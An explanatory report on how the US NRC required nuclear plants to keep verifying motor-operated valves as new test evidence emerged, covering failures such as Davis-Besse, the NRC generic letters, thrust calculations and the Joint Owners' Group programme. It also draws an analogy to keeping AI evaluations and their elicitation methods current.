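# Regulatory verification programmes that must incorporate new test evidence, and their use for AI evaluations

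## What is a verification programme that must take in new evidence?

A verification programme is a standing set of tests, analyses and records by which an operator shows that safety-critical equipment can still do its job. Some regulators require the operator not only to repeat the same tests but also to compare its results with those from similar equipment elsewhere, follow the relevant research, and change the programme when the evidence shows that its assumptions were wrong. The most fully documented case is that of motor-operated valves in American nuclear power plants. An electric motor and gearbox, together called the actuator, open and close these valves. A similar duty might suit the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) models, whose test methods and results go out of date within months.

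The valve case began with failures like the one at San Onofre Unit 1, a reactor in California. On 3 September 1981 a faulty power supply upset the steam generators there, and operators shut the reactor down. Pressure in the cooling system then fell far enough to trigger safety injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, reported in *Information Notice No. 81-31* (1981) that neither of the system's two trains could work. Its valves would not open against the pressure difference across them. The plant had tested these valves at every refuelling outage, but the NRC noted in *Bulletin 85-03* (1985) that the tests were not required to include a pressure difference. No harm followed, because the reactor's pressure stayed too high for the injection pumps to deliver water even through open valves. If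 the pressure had dropped further, as it would in a serious leak, the automatic supply of water would have failed.

The NRC attributed the failure mainly to wrongly set switches, but research suggested that better maintenance would not be enough. In 1988 and 1989 the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, working for the NRC, opened and closed valves against the violent flow that a broken pipe would cause. The NRC reported in *Information Notice No. 90-40* (1990) that some of them suffered considerable internal damage, although the same valves had worked normally in gentler flow tests. Such a valve could pass a mild routine test at every outage for the life of the plant and still fail in the accident it was installed to handle.

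### The valves and the organisations behind them

In a gate valve, the actuator drives a stem that slides a disk across the pipe. Water or steam presses the disk against its seat, and the actuator has to overcome the resulting friction. A torque switch cuts off the motor when the turning force reaches a preset limit. This protects the parts from damage, but if the limit is too low, the motor stops before the disk finishes moving. The Davis-Besse plant had a version of this problem in June 1985, when it lost all its feedwater, the water that carries heat away through the steam generators. Two valves on the auxiliary supply had closed by mistake and would not reopen from the control room, so staff had to turn the handwheels. The NRC reported that in later tests by the plant's owner, the valves opened against a low pressure difference but failed to open against a high one.

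Some motor-operated valves must open in an accident to let emergency water in. Others are open during normal operation and must close if a pipe breaks downstream, so that the reactor does not lose its coolant through the break. Design-basis conditions are the pressures, flows, temperatures and other loads of the accidents that a plant must be able to withstand. They can include a weak electrical supply. In a letter to all plants, *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (1989), the NRC pointed out that a valve may have to move against its full design pressure while low voltage weakens its motor.

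The licensee, the company licensed to operate a plant, is responsible for the plant's safety. The regulator (here the NRC) sets requirements, reviews programmes and sends inspectors, but leaves much of the choice of test method to the licensee. A vendor makes the valve or the actuator and estimates the force that the valve will need. Licensees whose reactors share a design form an owners' group to split the cost of tests and share the data. Research bodies run experiments that few plants could run alone. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does so for the utilities, and the Idaho laboratory did so for the regulator. The licensee remains responsible even when it uses others' work, so if it relies on a vendor's estimate, it must still show that the estimate is valid for its own valve.

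### Three kinds of duty

A regulator can ask for proof of safety in roughly three ways. One-time approval requires the vendor or operator to show that equipment is fit before it is used, and the approval then stands until the design changes. It allows severe testing, because engineers can destroy a prototype, but any error in the original assumptions remains after the equipment is installed. Licensees found many such errors once they began testing installed valves in earnest. In *Periodic Verification of Design-Basis Capability of Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valves* (1996), the NRC reported significant weaknesses in the valves' design and qualification. Some valves failed during the tests, and analysis of the results showed that others, which had worked, might not have done so under design-basis conditions.

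A fixed periodic test repeats the same check at set intervals. One example is the stroke-time test in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for nuclear plants. Staff open and close a valve, usually with no pressure or flow in the line, and time the movement. This is a static test, whereas a dynamic test moves the valve against flow and a pressure difference. The NRC saw some value in stroke timing because it exercises the valve, gives some measure of whether the valve will respond when needed, and can reveal deterioration, particularly in valves with direct-current motors.

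However, repeating a test gives no information about a fault that the test cannot detect. Suppose a valve too weak for accident conditions is as likely to pass the static test as a sound one. Each pass multiplies the odds that the valve is sound by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1, so twenty passes leave the odds unchanged.

An updating programme makes the operator responsible for the quality of the test as well as its result. The operator must change the tests, the acceptance limits and the test intervals when the evidence changes. In 1996 the NRC asked every licensee to verify periodically that its safety-related valves could still function and to account for the effects of ageing. It also described effective programmes as ones that licensees adjust from time to time based on how the valves perform. A federal regulation now requires licensees to have a programme of this general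 kind.

A fixed test still has advantages. It is easy to inspect, its results stay comparable for decades, and an operator cannot quietly make it easier. An operator that is free to improve a test can also weaken it, so an updating programme needs someone outside the company to review the reasons for each change.

### The five parts of an updating programme

An operator with such a programme must validate performance under the conditions that matter, pool results across similar equipment, follow outside research, revise the programme, and act on equipment already in service. These duties are worth distinguishing because an operator can do one well and neglect another.

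For valves, validation at first meant dynamic tests. In 1989 the NRC recommended that licensees test each valve at its design-basis pressure difference or flow where practicable. Often it is not practicable. For example, licensees do not break a steam pipe in a working plant to see whether a valve will close, and the NRC expressly did not ask them to. A licensee could instead use tests of a comparable valve or a prototype. If it had neither, it could set the switches using the best data available and obtain proper test data within the schedule. A harsher test is not always better. EPRI's simulated pipe breaks damaged some valves, and in 1996 the NRC declined to name dynamic testing as the preferred method for periodic checks. The licensee does need a sound account of how its test relates to the accident conditions it cannot reproduce.

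Pooling evidence across plants is useful because a failure at one can be evidence about similar equipment at others. In October 1988, a butterfly valve (its disk turns on a shaft inside the pipe) at the Catawba plant failed to open against a high pressure difference. The licensee concluded that the vendor had assumed too little friction because it underestimated how much the seat material would harden with age. The licensee's engineers recommended new switch settings for 56 valves at Catawba's two units. A database search then found about 300 butterfly valves from the same manufacturer at 12 other reactor units, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-21* (1990).

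The Joint Owners' Group (JOG) programme, which licensees began in 1997, arranged such sharing in advance. Licensees of 98 reactor units committed to it, and *Joint Owners' Group (JOG) Motor Operated Valve Periodic Verification Program Summary* (Damerell, Spears and colleagues, 2010) sets out its findings. However, the NRC had observed in 1996 that some valves needed significantly less force in dynamic tests than apparently identical ones, so a licensee that took the lower figure from pooled results could have badly underestimated the force its own valve needed.

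Outside research may be relevant to a plant even if it was done for another purpose. While testing safety and relief valves, EPRI found that certain valves used to isolate relief valves did not close fully under conditions close to those of their intended service. The NRC passed this finding on to licensees in *Bulletin 81-02* (1981). Watching research also involves deciding whether it applies. After the Idaho tests, the NRC (1990) asked licensees of boiling-water reactors to decide whether the results applied to their own valves. It suggested reasons the data might not apply, such as differences in valve size, manufacturer, internal clearances and the materials of the sliding surfaces. Licensees had to report the criteria they used to decide whether a valve was deficient, so simply asserting that their valves were different would not have met the request.

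Research sometimes changes the meaning of results already on file, and the programme then needs revision. EPRI found that the force needed to move a gate valve can rise with repeated strokes before levelling off. A licensee that measured the force early and treated the figure as permanent would overstate its margin, which is the amount by which the equipment's capability exceeds what is required, after allowing for uncertainties. The licensee might respond by using a larger allowance, changing the test or testing more often.

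Revision can also loosen a programme. In 1989 the NRC recommended a maximum interval of five years or three refuelling outages, whichever was longer, unless the licensee could justify a longer one. By 1996 it would accept intervals of up to ten years if the licensee checked the assumptions behind the longer interval against results from the initial period. In its *Inspection Manual*, the NRC directs inspectors to verify that licensees have incorporated test results into the design and set-up calculations for the valves.

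Revising a programme changes future tests, but valves already installed may be too weak. In October 1990 the NRC therefore asked licensees of boiling-water reactors to determine the capability of certain isolation valves as installed. It gave them 120 days to identify deficient valves, and 18 months or until the end of the next refuelling outage, whichever came later, to correct them. The NRC did not shut the reactors down, and its own safety assessment and another by the owners' group supported the delay, although each licensee had to check that those assessments applied to its plant. In the meantime, the NRC wanted licensees to consider raising switch settings where the valve and motor could withstand it, and to train staff for a pipe break that a deficient valve might not isolate.

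### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, run under stated conditions. To measure an ability, evaluators might give the model a set of programs with security flaws and count how many flaws it finds. To study a tendency, they might give it a goal and access to a computer, and see whether it stays within its permissions. Developers run evaluations to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. They may also run them during training, hoping to notice a dangerous ability before anyone outside can use it.

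The result depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that evaluators use to try to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails a task on a single attempt may succeed with a better prompt, suitable software and a hundred tries. Like the pressure and flow in a valve test, elicitation determines how much of the relevant behaviour the test can show. But a gentle test overstates the strength of a weak valve, which passes, and understates the ability of a model with a dangerous capability, which fails.

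Developers can assemble such results into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a simple safety case, a developer might argue that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack because it failed the relevant tasks and the evaluators' elicitation was as good as any attacker's could be. If somebody later publishes a better elicitation method, the second reason may fail. The argument would then no longer support its conclusion, even though every recorded score would still be accurate.

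Regulators could apply any of the three duties to these tests. They could require one evaluation before release, the same evaluation every six months, or a programme whose tasks and elicitation methods must keep pace with research. Motor-operated valves are the main example here because the rule, the test data, the regulator's review and the later inspections are all public, so outsiders can follow the third kind of duty from beginning to end. Damerell and colleagues reprint the NRC's review alongside their own account of the JOG programme, and Nuclear Engineering International has reported what licensees were still getting wrong when the NRC finished a round of inspections at the end of 2022.

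## Why did routine tests fail to show whether the valves would work?

When engineers chose a valve's motor and gearbox, they calculated the force the valve would need in an accident. Later experiments showed that the friction figure in this calculation was too low for many valves, and the routine static test did not check that figure.

### Davis-Besse and Bulletin 85-03

On 9 June 1985, an operator at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, pressed the wrong two buttons while trying to start the auxiliary feedwater supply. The buttons signalled a broken steam line at each of the two steam generators, so the control system closed two auxiliary feedwater valves, as designed. A supervisor corrected the mistake about a minute later, but both valves stuck shut.

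The torque bypass switches were set incorrectly. The disk of a closed gate valve sits tightly in its seat and needs extra force to start moving, so the bypass prevents the torque switch from stopping the motor during the first part of the opening stroke. Staff had set the bypass to end after 5 per cent of the stroke. According to the NRC, the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, later concluded that this was too short for opening the valves against a large pressure difference. The company's procedure also did not allow for the handwheel turns that take up slack in the mechanism. The torque switches therefore stopped the motors before the disks had fully left their seats.

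In Toledo Edison's tests after the event, one valve opened against 350 pounds per square inch (psi), barely opened against 750, and failed twice against 1,050. The other valve failed one of three tests at 1,050 psi, so even a test at full pressure could have missed the fault if it was run only once.

One of these valves had already failed in March 1984, when it closed during another upset and staff had to open it by hand. The company's engineers thought the motor had driven the disk too far into its seat, so they lowered the closing torque setting. They then tested the valve without a pressure difference, found no problem, and declared it operable. That test could not show whether they had fixed the cause of the failure, and the valve failed again fifteen months later.

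The NRC (1988) said the Davis-Besse event prompted Bulletin 85-03, which it sent to all plants in November 1985 to request better valve settings. The event was not the only reason, since the bulletin also described a failure at the Sequoyah plant a month earlier and several older ones. In 1976, two valves at the Trojan plant had failed to open because their torque switches activated too early, the same fault as at Davis-Besse nine years later. Both auxiliary pumps at Davis-Besse also shut themselves down, but the NRC judged that the failure of the two valves was enough by itself to keep auxiliary water from both steam generators.

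The NRC also had some evidence that wrong settings were common. In 1984 it hired the Oak Ridge National Laboratory to test equipment that records a valve's motor current, torque and switch movements during a stroke. The laboratory's researchers recorded 36 valves at four sites. Three-quarters had a wrongly set bypass switch, and on 56 per cent the bypass ended before the valve had fully unseated. The NRC cautioned that an abnormal setting did not always mean an inoperable valve, and 36 valves is a small sample. Still, the regular stroke-time test could not have exposed such errors reliably, because it does not check how the switches are set.

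Bulletin 85-03 covered only valves in certain high-pressure injection and emergency feedwater systems. The NRC asked licensees to work out the largest pressure difference each valve could face, set the switches accordingly, and test the valve at that pressure difference or justify another method. Scarbrough (2023), an NRC engineer who worked on the programme from its early years, recalls in *Motor-Operated Valve Historical Perspective* that licensees mostly ran static tests. He reports that the results indicated that about 8 per cent of the valves might not have worked under design-basis conditions. Because licensees ran so few dynamic tests, that figure must have depended heavily on calculation, and it was probably too low if the calculations used the customary friction figures.

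### Generic Letter 89-10

In June 1989, the NRC sent all plants Generic Letter 89-10, which extended the work to every safety-related motor-operated valve. Its staff had extrapolated from the Bulletin 85-03 results and expected valves to fail under design-basis conditions much more often than earlier estimates implied. Licensees had five years or three refuelling outages, whichever was longer, to review what each valve had to do, set its switches and carry out practicable dynamic tests. The NRC also asked them to analyse every failure and look for trends at least every two years or after each refuelling outage.

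The letter also covered valves that someone might put in the wrong position by mistake, as the operator had at Davis-Besse. The Boiling Water Reactor Owners' Group (BWROG) objected that this enlarged the set of failures a plant must be able to withstand, and that the NRC should have made the change through formal rulemaking. In two of the letter's seven supplements, the NRC dropped mispositioning from its scope, for boiling-water reactors in 1992 and for pressurised-water reactors, the type at Davis-Besse, in 1996. In the other five, the NRC reported on workshops, adjusted the schedule, sped up work on the boiling-water reactors' isolation valves and addressed the accuracy of the instruments licensees used to measure thrust.

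### How much force a valve needs

To estimate the force, or thrust, needed to close a gate valve, engineers add three loads:

required thrust = valve factor × disk area × pressure difference + stem pressure load + packing friction

The disk area multiplied by the pressure difference gives the force pressing the disk sideways against its seat. The valve factor, which depends mainly on friction, converts that into the force needed to slide the disk. The stem pressure load is the force of fluid inside the valve pushing the stem outwards, which resists closing. Packing friction comes from the seal around the stem.

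In an invented example, a valve's disk has an area of 78.5 square inches and a pressure difference of 1,000 psi across it. The actuator can deliver 35,000 pounds of thrust. The margin here is the surplus or shortfall in thrust as a percentage of the thrust required.

| | Valve factor 0.3 | Valve factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding the disk | 23,550 lb | 39,250 lb |
| Stem pressure load | 3,142 lb | 3,142 lb |
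| Packing friction | 1,500 lb | 1,500 lb |
| Required thrust | 28,192 lb | 43,892 lb |
| Actuator output | 35,000 lb | 35,000 lb |
| Margin | +24 per cent | −20 per cent |

In a static test, the first two loads are absent. The actuator has to overcome little more than the packing friction until the disk reaches its seat, so the valve passes easily in both cases, whatever its true valve factor. If that factor is above about 0.39, this valve would fail in the accident.

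A dynamic test at reduced pressure is better, but it can still mislead staff who record only whether the valve closed. With a valve factor of 0.5, the example valve closes against any pressure difference up to about 790 psi, so it could pass a test below that pressure and still fail to close at 1,000 psi. If instruments measure the thrust, engineers can subtract the stem and packing loads, work out the valve factor, and use it to calculate the thrust needed at 1,000 psi. That works only if the valve factor is the same at 1,000 psi as it was in the test.

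Static tests with the right instruments measure the actuator's output and show whether it has declined. They don't show whether that output is enough to provide the thrust the valve requires in operation. As the NRC pointed out in 1996, the required thrust depends strongly on the pressure difference and flow across the disk, and a static test has neither.

### What the Idaho laboratory found

The Idaho laboratory set out to measure what routine tests did not, for valves that must close if a pipe breaks outside the containment building. In 1988 its engineers tested two six-inch gate valves with high-temperature water at Wyle Laboratory in Huntsville, Alabama. In 1989 they tested three six-inch and three ten-inch gate valves at a Kraftwerk Union facility in West Germany, using steam, hot water and cold water. All the valves had flexible wedge disks, and they came from four manufacturers.

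The engineers checked each valve for leaks and opened and closed it hot, cold, and against normal flow. They then closed it against a blowdown, the rush of fluid through a broken pipe. They had chosen motors and switch settings meant to close the valves whatever the usual equation predicted. One six-inch valve still did not close completely, because its torque switch tripped after the thrust had passed 23,000 pounds.

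The NRC compared the thrust measured in 18 blowdown tests with the thrust the equation predicted. The prediction was too low in all 18 tests with a valve factor of 0.3, and in ten of them with a factor of 0.5. One of those ten tests used cold water, so escaping steam was not the whole explanation. The highest thrust required was 40,000 pounds, for a ten-inch valve closing against steam at 1,400 psi.

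Four of the valves also suffered internal damage or behaved unpredictably. In some blowdowns the damage began before the valve was half closed and raised the thrust needed for the rest of the stroke. The force balance has no term for damage, so a valve factor measured in normal flow could not have predicted these results. Tests that closed a valve from a partly open position did not predict them either, because the damage accumulated over the full stroke.

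The Idaho tests were also relevant to plants that had just reset their bypass switches after Davis-Besse. Some licensees had assumed that an opening valve needs the most thrust as the disk leaves its seat. In some tests, the required thrust peaked much later, after a bypass set on that assumption would have ended.

The Idaho tests covered only a few gate valves with one kind of disk, so they could not show how other valves would behave. However, the NRC told licensees in *Information Notice No. 90-72* that British and West German researchers had found internal damage in tests of gate valves with a different design, parallel disks. The NRC advised plants to consider the Idaho results for all their motor-operated valves, not only the types tested.

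### What EPRI's larger programme added

EPRI wanted a method for predicting the thrust or torque needed by valves that licensees could not test under design-basis conditions. It tested gate valves, butterfly valves and globe valves, in which a plug moves against a ring-shaped seat. It ran some tests in laboratory flow loops and others on valves installed in plants. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-48* (1996) summarised the results, which confirmed the central Idaho finding that gate valves typically needed more thrust than their vendors had predicted.

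EPRI attributed the errors to incomplete equations, wide variation in friction, and small details of manufacture. For instance, the rounding of the edges on a disk's seat and guide slots was critical to how a gate valve performed and whether engineers could predict it. This helps to explain why valves that looked identical on paper could need quite different amounts of thrust. Traditional methods also gave too low a figure for some globe valves, and some manufacturers' figures for butterfly valves could be too low, especially near bends in the pipe.

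The rise in force with repeated strokes depended on the water's temperature. Many gate valves have sliding surfaces made of Stellite, a hard alloy. Its friction rose and then levelled off in cold water, but settled quickly in hot water. Stellite's friction coefficient also fell as the pressure difference increased, so testing an undamaged valve at a reduced pressure difference would tend to overstate the valve factor and err on the safe side.

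The actuator's output was uncertain too. EPRI found that, at the same switch setting, an actuator could deliver up to 30 per cent less thrust when the valve worked against flow than it had in a static test. In the invented example, a 30 per cent loss would reduce the output from 35,000 to 24,500 pounds. The margin with a valve factor of 0.3 would then be about −13 per cent instead of +24 per cent, so the valve could fail even if the designer had estimated the friction correctly.

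When tests showed that valves needed more torque, some licensees hoped the actuators had strength to spare and removed a safety allowance from the calculation that Limitorque, the main actuator manufacturer in these programmes, used to size its products. NRC inspectors had learned on a 1993 visit to Limitorque that the values in the calculation came mainly from engineering judgement, not from tests. Preliminary Idaho results were mixed. Many motors were stronger than their rating, but some gearboxes were less efficient than assumed under heavy loads, and low voltage weakened some motors more than expected. People had trusted the calculation chiefly because few actuators had failed, but this was weak evidence because actuators in routine tests seldom had to deliver the thrust that an accident would require.

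### Why more frequent tests did not help

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how often standby equipment is out of action without anyone knowing. Suppose a valve starts in working order and develops faults at a constant rate, and each test finds any fault, which staff then repair. Shortly after a test the chance of an undetected fault is close to zero. It rises almost in a straight line to about the failure rate multiplied by the test interval, just before the next test. The average is half of that:

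average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

If a valve has a failure rate of one in a million per hour and is tested every quarter (2,190 hours), its average unavailability is about 0.0011, so it would fail to respond to roughly one emergency in 900.

The estimate changes if the quarterly test can detect only half of the faults and the rest stay hidden for ten years, until an overhaul or a full test. The detectable half contributes about 0.0005 to the probability of failure. The hidden half has a test interval of 87,600 hours and contributes about 0.0219. The total is 0.022, so the valve would fail in about one emergency in 45, roughly twenty times as often as first estimated.

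Testing every month instead of every quarter would add 80 tests over the ten years and reduce that total only from 0.0224 to 0.0221. A single full test at the five-year mark would reduce it to about 0.0115. Most of the total comes from the hidden faults, and the only remedies are to look for them or prevent them.

Such faults have occurred in the keys of motor-operated valves, which are small pieces of metal that lock parts such as a gear and its shaft together. The NRC counted 73 reports of problems with these keys between January 1990 and September 1995. Maintenance staff found some of the failures in valves that had operated satisfactorily and passed every previous surveillance test.

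For valves like those at Davis-Besse, even the estimate of 0.022 is too low, because the formula assumes that the valve works when it enters service. A valve whose motor is too weak, or whose bypass ends too early, cannot operate in the worst accident it is meant to handle, even on its first day. Its unavailability for that accident is 1, whatever the test interval.

A second valve adds less protection than it would if the two failed independently, because engineers tend to size both valves with the same equation and technicians set them by the same procedure. If failures were independent and each valve had an unavailability of 0.0011, the probability of both being unavailable at once would be about 1.2 in a million. At Davis-Besse, the two valves, each serving a different steam generator, had the same kind of setting error and failed within the same minute.

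### Why the NRC did not require dynamic tests everywhere

Dynamic tests exposed many weak valves, but a plant could not use them to reproduce every accident. The NRC said that licensees used pumps for almost all of their flow tests, and warned that extrapolating from these tests to a blowdown, the rush of fluid out of a broken pipe, might not be enough to show that a gate valve would work. Even a well-run dynamic test in the plant was therefore still only a partial test of a valve that must close against a broken pipe.

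Severe tests can also damage equipment, as EPRI's blowdowns did, so a licensee that repeated one in a plant could make a sound valve defective. EPRI found that gate valves with carbon steel guides and tight clearances might even fail to close. Milder dynamic tests are less risky but may still speed up wear. A licensee also could not simply raise the torque switch setting until every valve passed. The NRC warned that a higher setting can put greater force on the valve's parts whenever the valve moves with little or no load, as it does in routine tests.

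Testing valves also exposes workers to radiation. The NRC's *Task II.E.6* records that, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the agency considered whether its requirements for valve tests were adequate. Analysts working for the agency assumed that better testing and maintenance would reduce the frequency of the relevant accidents by 5 per cent. Over the remaining lives of 144 reactors, this would spare the public an expected 30,000 person-rem (the total dose across everyone exposed), but the testing would expose workers to about 89,000 person-rem.

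That comparison is weaker than it looks because the NRC called the 5 per cent figure highly judgemental, and the analysts chose it before anyone knew how many valves were too weak. The proposal also covered all safety-related valves, not only those with motors. The cost estimate was also a poor forecast. The analysts put the total at $68 million, less than half a million dollars per reactor, but Scarbrough reports that Generic Letter 89-10 cost several million dollars at each plant. He adds that the boiling-water reactor owners, who had objected to part of the letter, later judged the cost acceptable because the programmes had resolved so many deficiencies.

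The NRC therefore stuck with dynamic tests where they were practicable, and a licensee had to repeat a test only if it replaced the valve or changed it so much that the old result no longer applied. For other valves, researchers looked for ways to learn more from milder tests. *Gate valve and motor-operator research findings*, a report on the Idaho work, describes two methods that use data from less severe tests to estimate how well an actuator would convert torque into thrust under design-basis conditions.

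In March 1994, the NRC stated in the sixth supplement to Generic Letter 89-10 that no licensee had adequately justified relying on static test data alone for its periodic checks. EPRI's prediction method, which the NRC approved with conditions in March 1996, let a licensee calculate an upper limit on the thrust its valve would need and use a static test to check that the actuator could still deliver it. For valves within the method's scope, this avoided the wear and radiation exposure of repeated dynamic tests, but the calculation's reliability depended on how closely the valve matched those EPRI had tested.

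## What obliges a licensee to act on new evidence?

In the United States, a licensee's obligation to follow valve research and change its test programme to match comes from several sources rather than a single rule. They are a letter, the licensee's written reply, a regulation, an engineering code, and two general rules on correcting and reporting defects, and they differ in legal force. The NRC's *Guidelines for Inservice Testing at Nuclear Power Plants* (2020) explains that binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders, so a letter to licensees is not itself binding.

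### A request with a compulsory answer

In September 1996 the NRC sent Generic Letter 96-05 to every company with a reactor operating licence or construction permit, requesting periodic checks of valve capability. Each company's programme had to account for deterioration that raises the thrust or torque a valve needs or reduces what its actuator delivers. Licensees that already had a programme under Generic Letter 89-10 were to review it in light of the new letter.

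A licensee could decline the request, but it had to tell the NRC in writing within 60 days whether it would do as asked. If it agreed, it had to give a schedule. If it refused, it had to describe its alternative and explain why that would be safe. It also had to submit a summary of the programme within 180 days, or when it reported that it had finished its Generic Letter 89-10 work, whichever was later. The licensee gave these answers under oath or affirmation. The NRC could demand them under the Atomic Energy Act and its own regulation 10 CFR 50.54(f), in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR).

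The NRC estimated that each response would take 75 hours, which is little compared with the testing itself. But a licensee that refused had to explain under oath why its plant was safe without the programme, and the NRC could then inspect the plant or issue an order.

The NRC closed its reviews at the 98 reactor units in the JOG programme because their licensees had committed to the programme. It reviewed the other five units separately. The NRC does not list a commitment as a binding requirement unless it writes the commitment into a licence or an order. In its 2006 evaluation of the programme, which Damerell and colleagues reprint, the NRC said it expected licensees to notify it if they departed from the programme or its schedule.

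### The regulation

In 1999 the NRC wrote the duty into its regulations, at 10 CFR 50.55a(b)(3)(ii). As of 20 July 2026, *Codes and standards* in eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations, requires licensees to follow the valve-testing provisions of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code. They must also have a programme "to ensure that MOVs continue to be capable" of performing their safety function under design-basis conditions.

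These are separate duties, so a licensee could pass every test in the code and still break the rule. The NRC added the programme requirement in 1999 to make up for weaknesses in the quarterly stroke-time tests that the code relied on. At first the requirement covered only licensees that had adopted ASME's newer operation and maintenance code. The others still had to meet their commitments and the general rules on quality.

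The duty to update has to come from the words "ensure" and "continue", because the sentence does not mention research, results from other plants, or revision. If later tests refute the friction figure behind a programme, the programme no longer ensures that the valve will work. This is an interpretation, but the NRC supported it by referring to both generic letters when it explained the 1999 rule. Such broad wording does not go out of date as valve research advances, but a licensee and an inspector can disagree about whether a particular finding requires a change.

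Under another regulation, General Design Criterion 1, licensees cannot rely on a recognised code alone. They must evaluate whether the code is adequate and supplement or modify it where necessary. The NRC's *Part 52, Functional Design and Qualification, and Preservice and Inservice Testing Programs* (2018), a procedure for inspectors at new plants, cites this criterion as part of the legal basis for valve testing.

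### Appendix III and the length of test intervals

ASME is a private body, and its code becomes law only when the NRC names an edition in the regulation. Appendix III, which ASME added in the 2009 Edition, replaced the quarterly stroke-time test for motor-operated valves. Plant staff now exercise each valve at least once every refuelling outage. They also run diagnostic tests to measure each valve's margin, which determines how long they can wait before the next test.

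Scarbrough's *Status of NRC Regulatory Activity on Motor-Operated Valves* (2024) sets out the requirements in slides for plant engineers. The slides carry a disclaimer that they might not represent an agreed NRC position. Before starting under Appendix III, a licensee must verify that each valve can meet its design-basis conditions. Its test programme must include both static and dynamic tests. If the licensee has too little data to calculate a test interval for a valve, it must test the valve again within two refuelling outages or three years, whichever is longer, and keep to that interval until it has enough data. No interval may exceed ten years.

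The licensee therefore needs data before it can test less often. The NRC had applied the same principle in 1996, when it set limits on a voluntary ASME alternative to stroke-time testing. It accepted a maximum test interval of ten years "based on current knowledge and experience". A licensee that chose an interval longer than five years or three refuelling outages had to check its assumptions against tests from the first five years or three outages.

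When the NRC accepted Appendix III in 2017, it made a similar check binding. Condition (A) of the regulation requires licensees to evaluate the adequacy of their diagnostic test intervals within five years or three refuelling outages of starting to use the appendix, whichever is longer. ASME then wrote this condition and two others on risk into its 2022 Edition, and the NRC waived all three for licensees that use that edition. Those licensees must still do the check, because the code now requires it. Condition (D), which still applies to every edition, requires licensees to verify that the stroke times in a plant's operating limits satisfy the assumptions in its safety analyses.

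The NRC can be slow to adopt new requirements: Appendix III was eight years old when the NRC accepted it, although the 2020 Edition took only about two years. According to Scarbrough, NRC staff were designing a process to adopt new editions every two years and, every year, code cases that need no conditions.

A faster process at the NRC would not by itself bring newer tests to a plant, because licensees have had to move to a more recent edition only at the start of each ten-year testing programme. In March 2023 the NRC proposed requiring this only every second programme, or about every twenty years, for licensees already using the 2020 Edition or later. A plant could then be using quite an old edition, and the general duty to ensure capability would matter more.

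### The ten conditions on the JOG programme

The NRC accepted the plan for the JOG programme in October 1997, subject to ten conditions. In 2006, after the tests were complete, the NRC restated each condition and gave its status.

| Condition | What it required | Status in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| A | The JOG had to submit a new report for approval after its dynamic tests | Met |
| B | Licensees had to justify their method of ranking valves by risk, unless they had helped to develop one the NRC had accepted | Licensees still had to use a justified method |
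| C | Licensees had to address the NRC's evaluations and justify any departure from the programme | Still in force |
| D | Licensees had to identify valves outside the programme's scope and justify a separate programme for them | Still in force |
| E | Licensees had to address information from the programme during and after the tests | Still in force |
| F | Every valve had to have enough margin to stay operable until its next test | Still in force |
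| G | Licensees could keep their own way of setting up valves if they justified it and allowed for uncertainties | Still in force |
| H | Licensees had to deal separately with any loss of actuator output | Still in force |
| I | The JOG had to check whether a static test shortly before a dynamic test affected the result | Resolved: the effect was negligible |
| J | Licensees had to group valves tested less than every five years with others tested more often, to check their assumptions | Replaced by the final test intervals |

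Condition E obliged licensees from the start to take account of results that emerged after the NRC approved the plan in 1997. A licensee had to report defects, decide whether experience elsewhere applied to its own valves, and consider whether those valves were still operable.

Under Condition F, new research can change how soon a licensee must test a valve. Suppose a valve has a margin of 6 per cent and loses at most 1 percentage point a year. It can go four years between tests, but not eight. If new research shows that the loss could be 2 points a year, even four years is too long. The licensee must then test sooner or increase the margin, even though the NRC has not changed any rule. The condition applied to valves of every risk ranking, so a licensee could not excuse a shortfall by showing that the valve mattered little to the plant's overall risk.

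Condition H required each licensee to look for degradation in its valve actuators, which the JOG had left out. The shared tests measured changes in the force that valves needed, but a weakening spring or ageing lubricant in the actuator could use up the same margin.

EPRI issued periodic updates and error notices that modified or limited its prediction method, which licensees could use to justify placing a valve in one of the JOG's less demanding classes. In 2006 the NRC also wrote that "licensees are responsible for addressing such updates and operational experience" when they carried out the JOG programme. It warned that experience might require changes to the programme's friction limits and test intervals.

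The conditions bound a licensee because it had committed to the JOG programme. It could instead propose and justify another approach. But a licensee that stayed in the programme and ignored EPRI's notices would have had trouble showing that it met the regulation, because its calculations might no longer ensure that its valves would work.

### Correcting and reporting defects

Two general rules cover what happens once someone finds a fault. Under Criterion XVI of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, licensees must ensure that conditions adverse to quality, such as failures and defective equipment, are "promptly identified and corrected". For significant conditions, they must also find the cause and prevent a recurrence. This rule binds every licensee whether or not the NRC issues a generic letter, and the NRC cited it in 1996 as one reason that valves already had to work. It applies once a licensee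 has reason to think something is wrong, but it doesn't require engineers to search other people's research for problems.

10 CFR Part 21 requires companies to pass on information about possible defects. A supplier that finds a possible defect in a safety-related product, but can't judge what it means for a customer's plant, has five days to tell the customer. The customer evaluates the problem and must report it to the NRC if it is a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. An initial report is due within two days and a written one within 30.

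An error in EPRI's method shows how these rules work together. EPRI had checked its predictions for gas flowing through butterfly valves against Idaho laboratory tests of three valves. All three had disks with one flat face, and the method never predicted a maximum torque lower than the measured one. Kalsi Engineering later tested a wider range of disk shapes in air, and wrote to EPRI on 10 September 2004 that the method predicted too little torque for some of them.

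EPRI reviewed the findings and issued an error notice on 22 October. Gasser (2004) passed it to the NRC in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant 10 CFR 21 Report*. The error affected predictions for valves closing against gas flow with the shaft on the downstream side of the disk. The prediction could be 5 per cent too low for a disk much like those in the Idaho tests, and 45 per cent too low for one with a shallow hollow in its front face. The method was meant for disks with flat front faces, but EPRI's documents described the front face as typically flat or slightly curved, which an engineer could reasonably have read as including the hollow disk. The software would then have run normally and given a wrong answer that was hard to detect.

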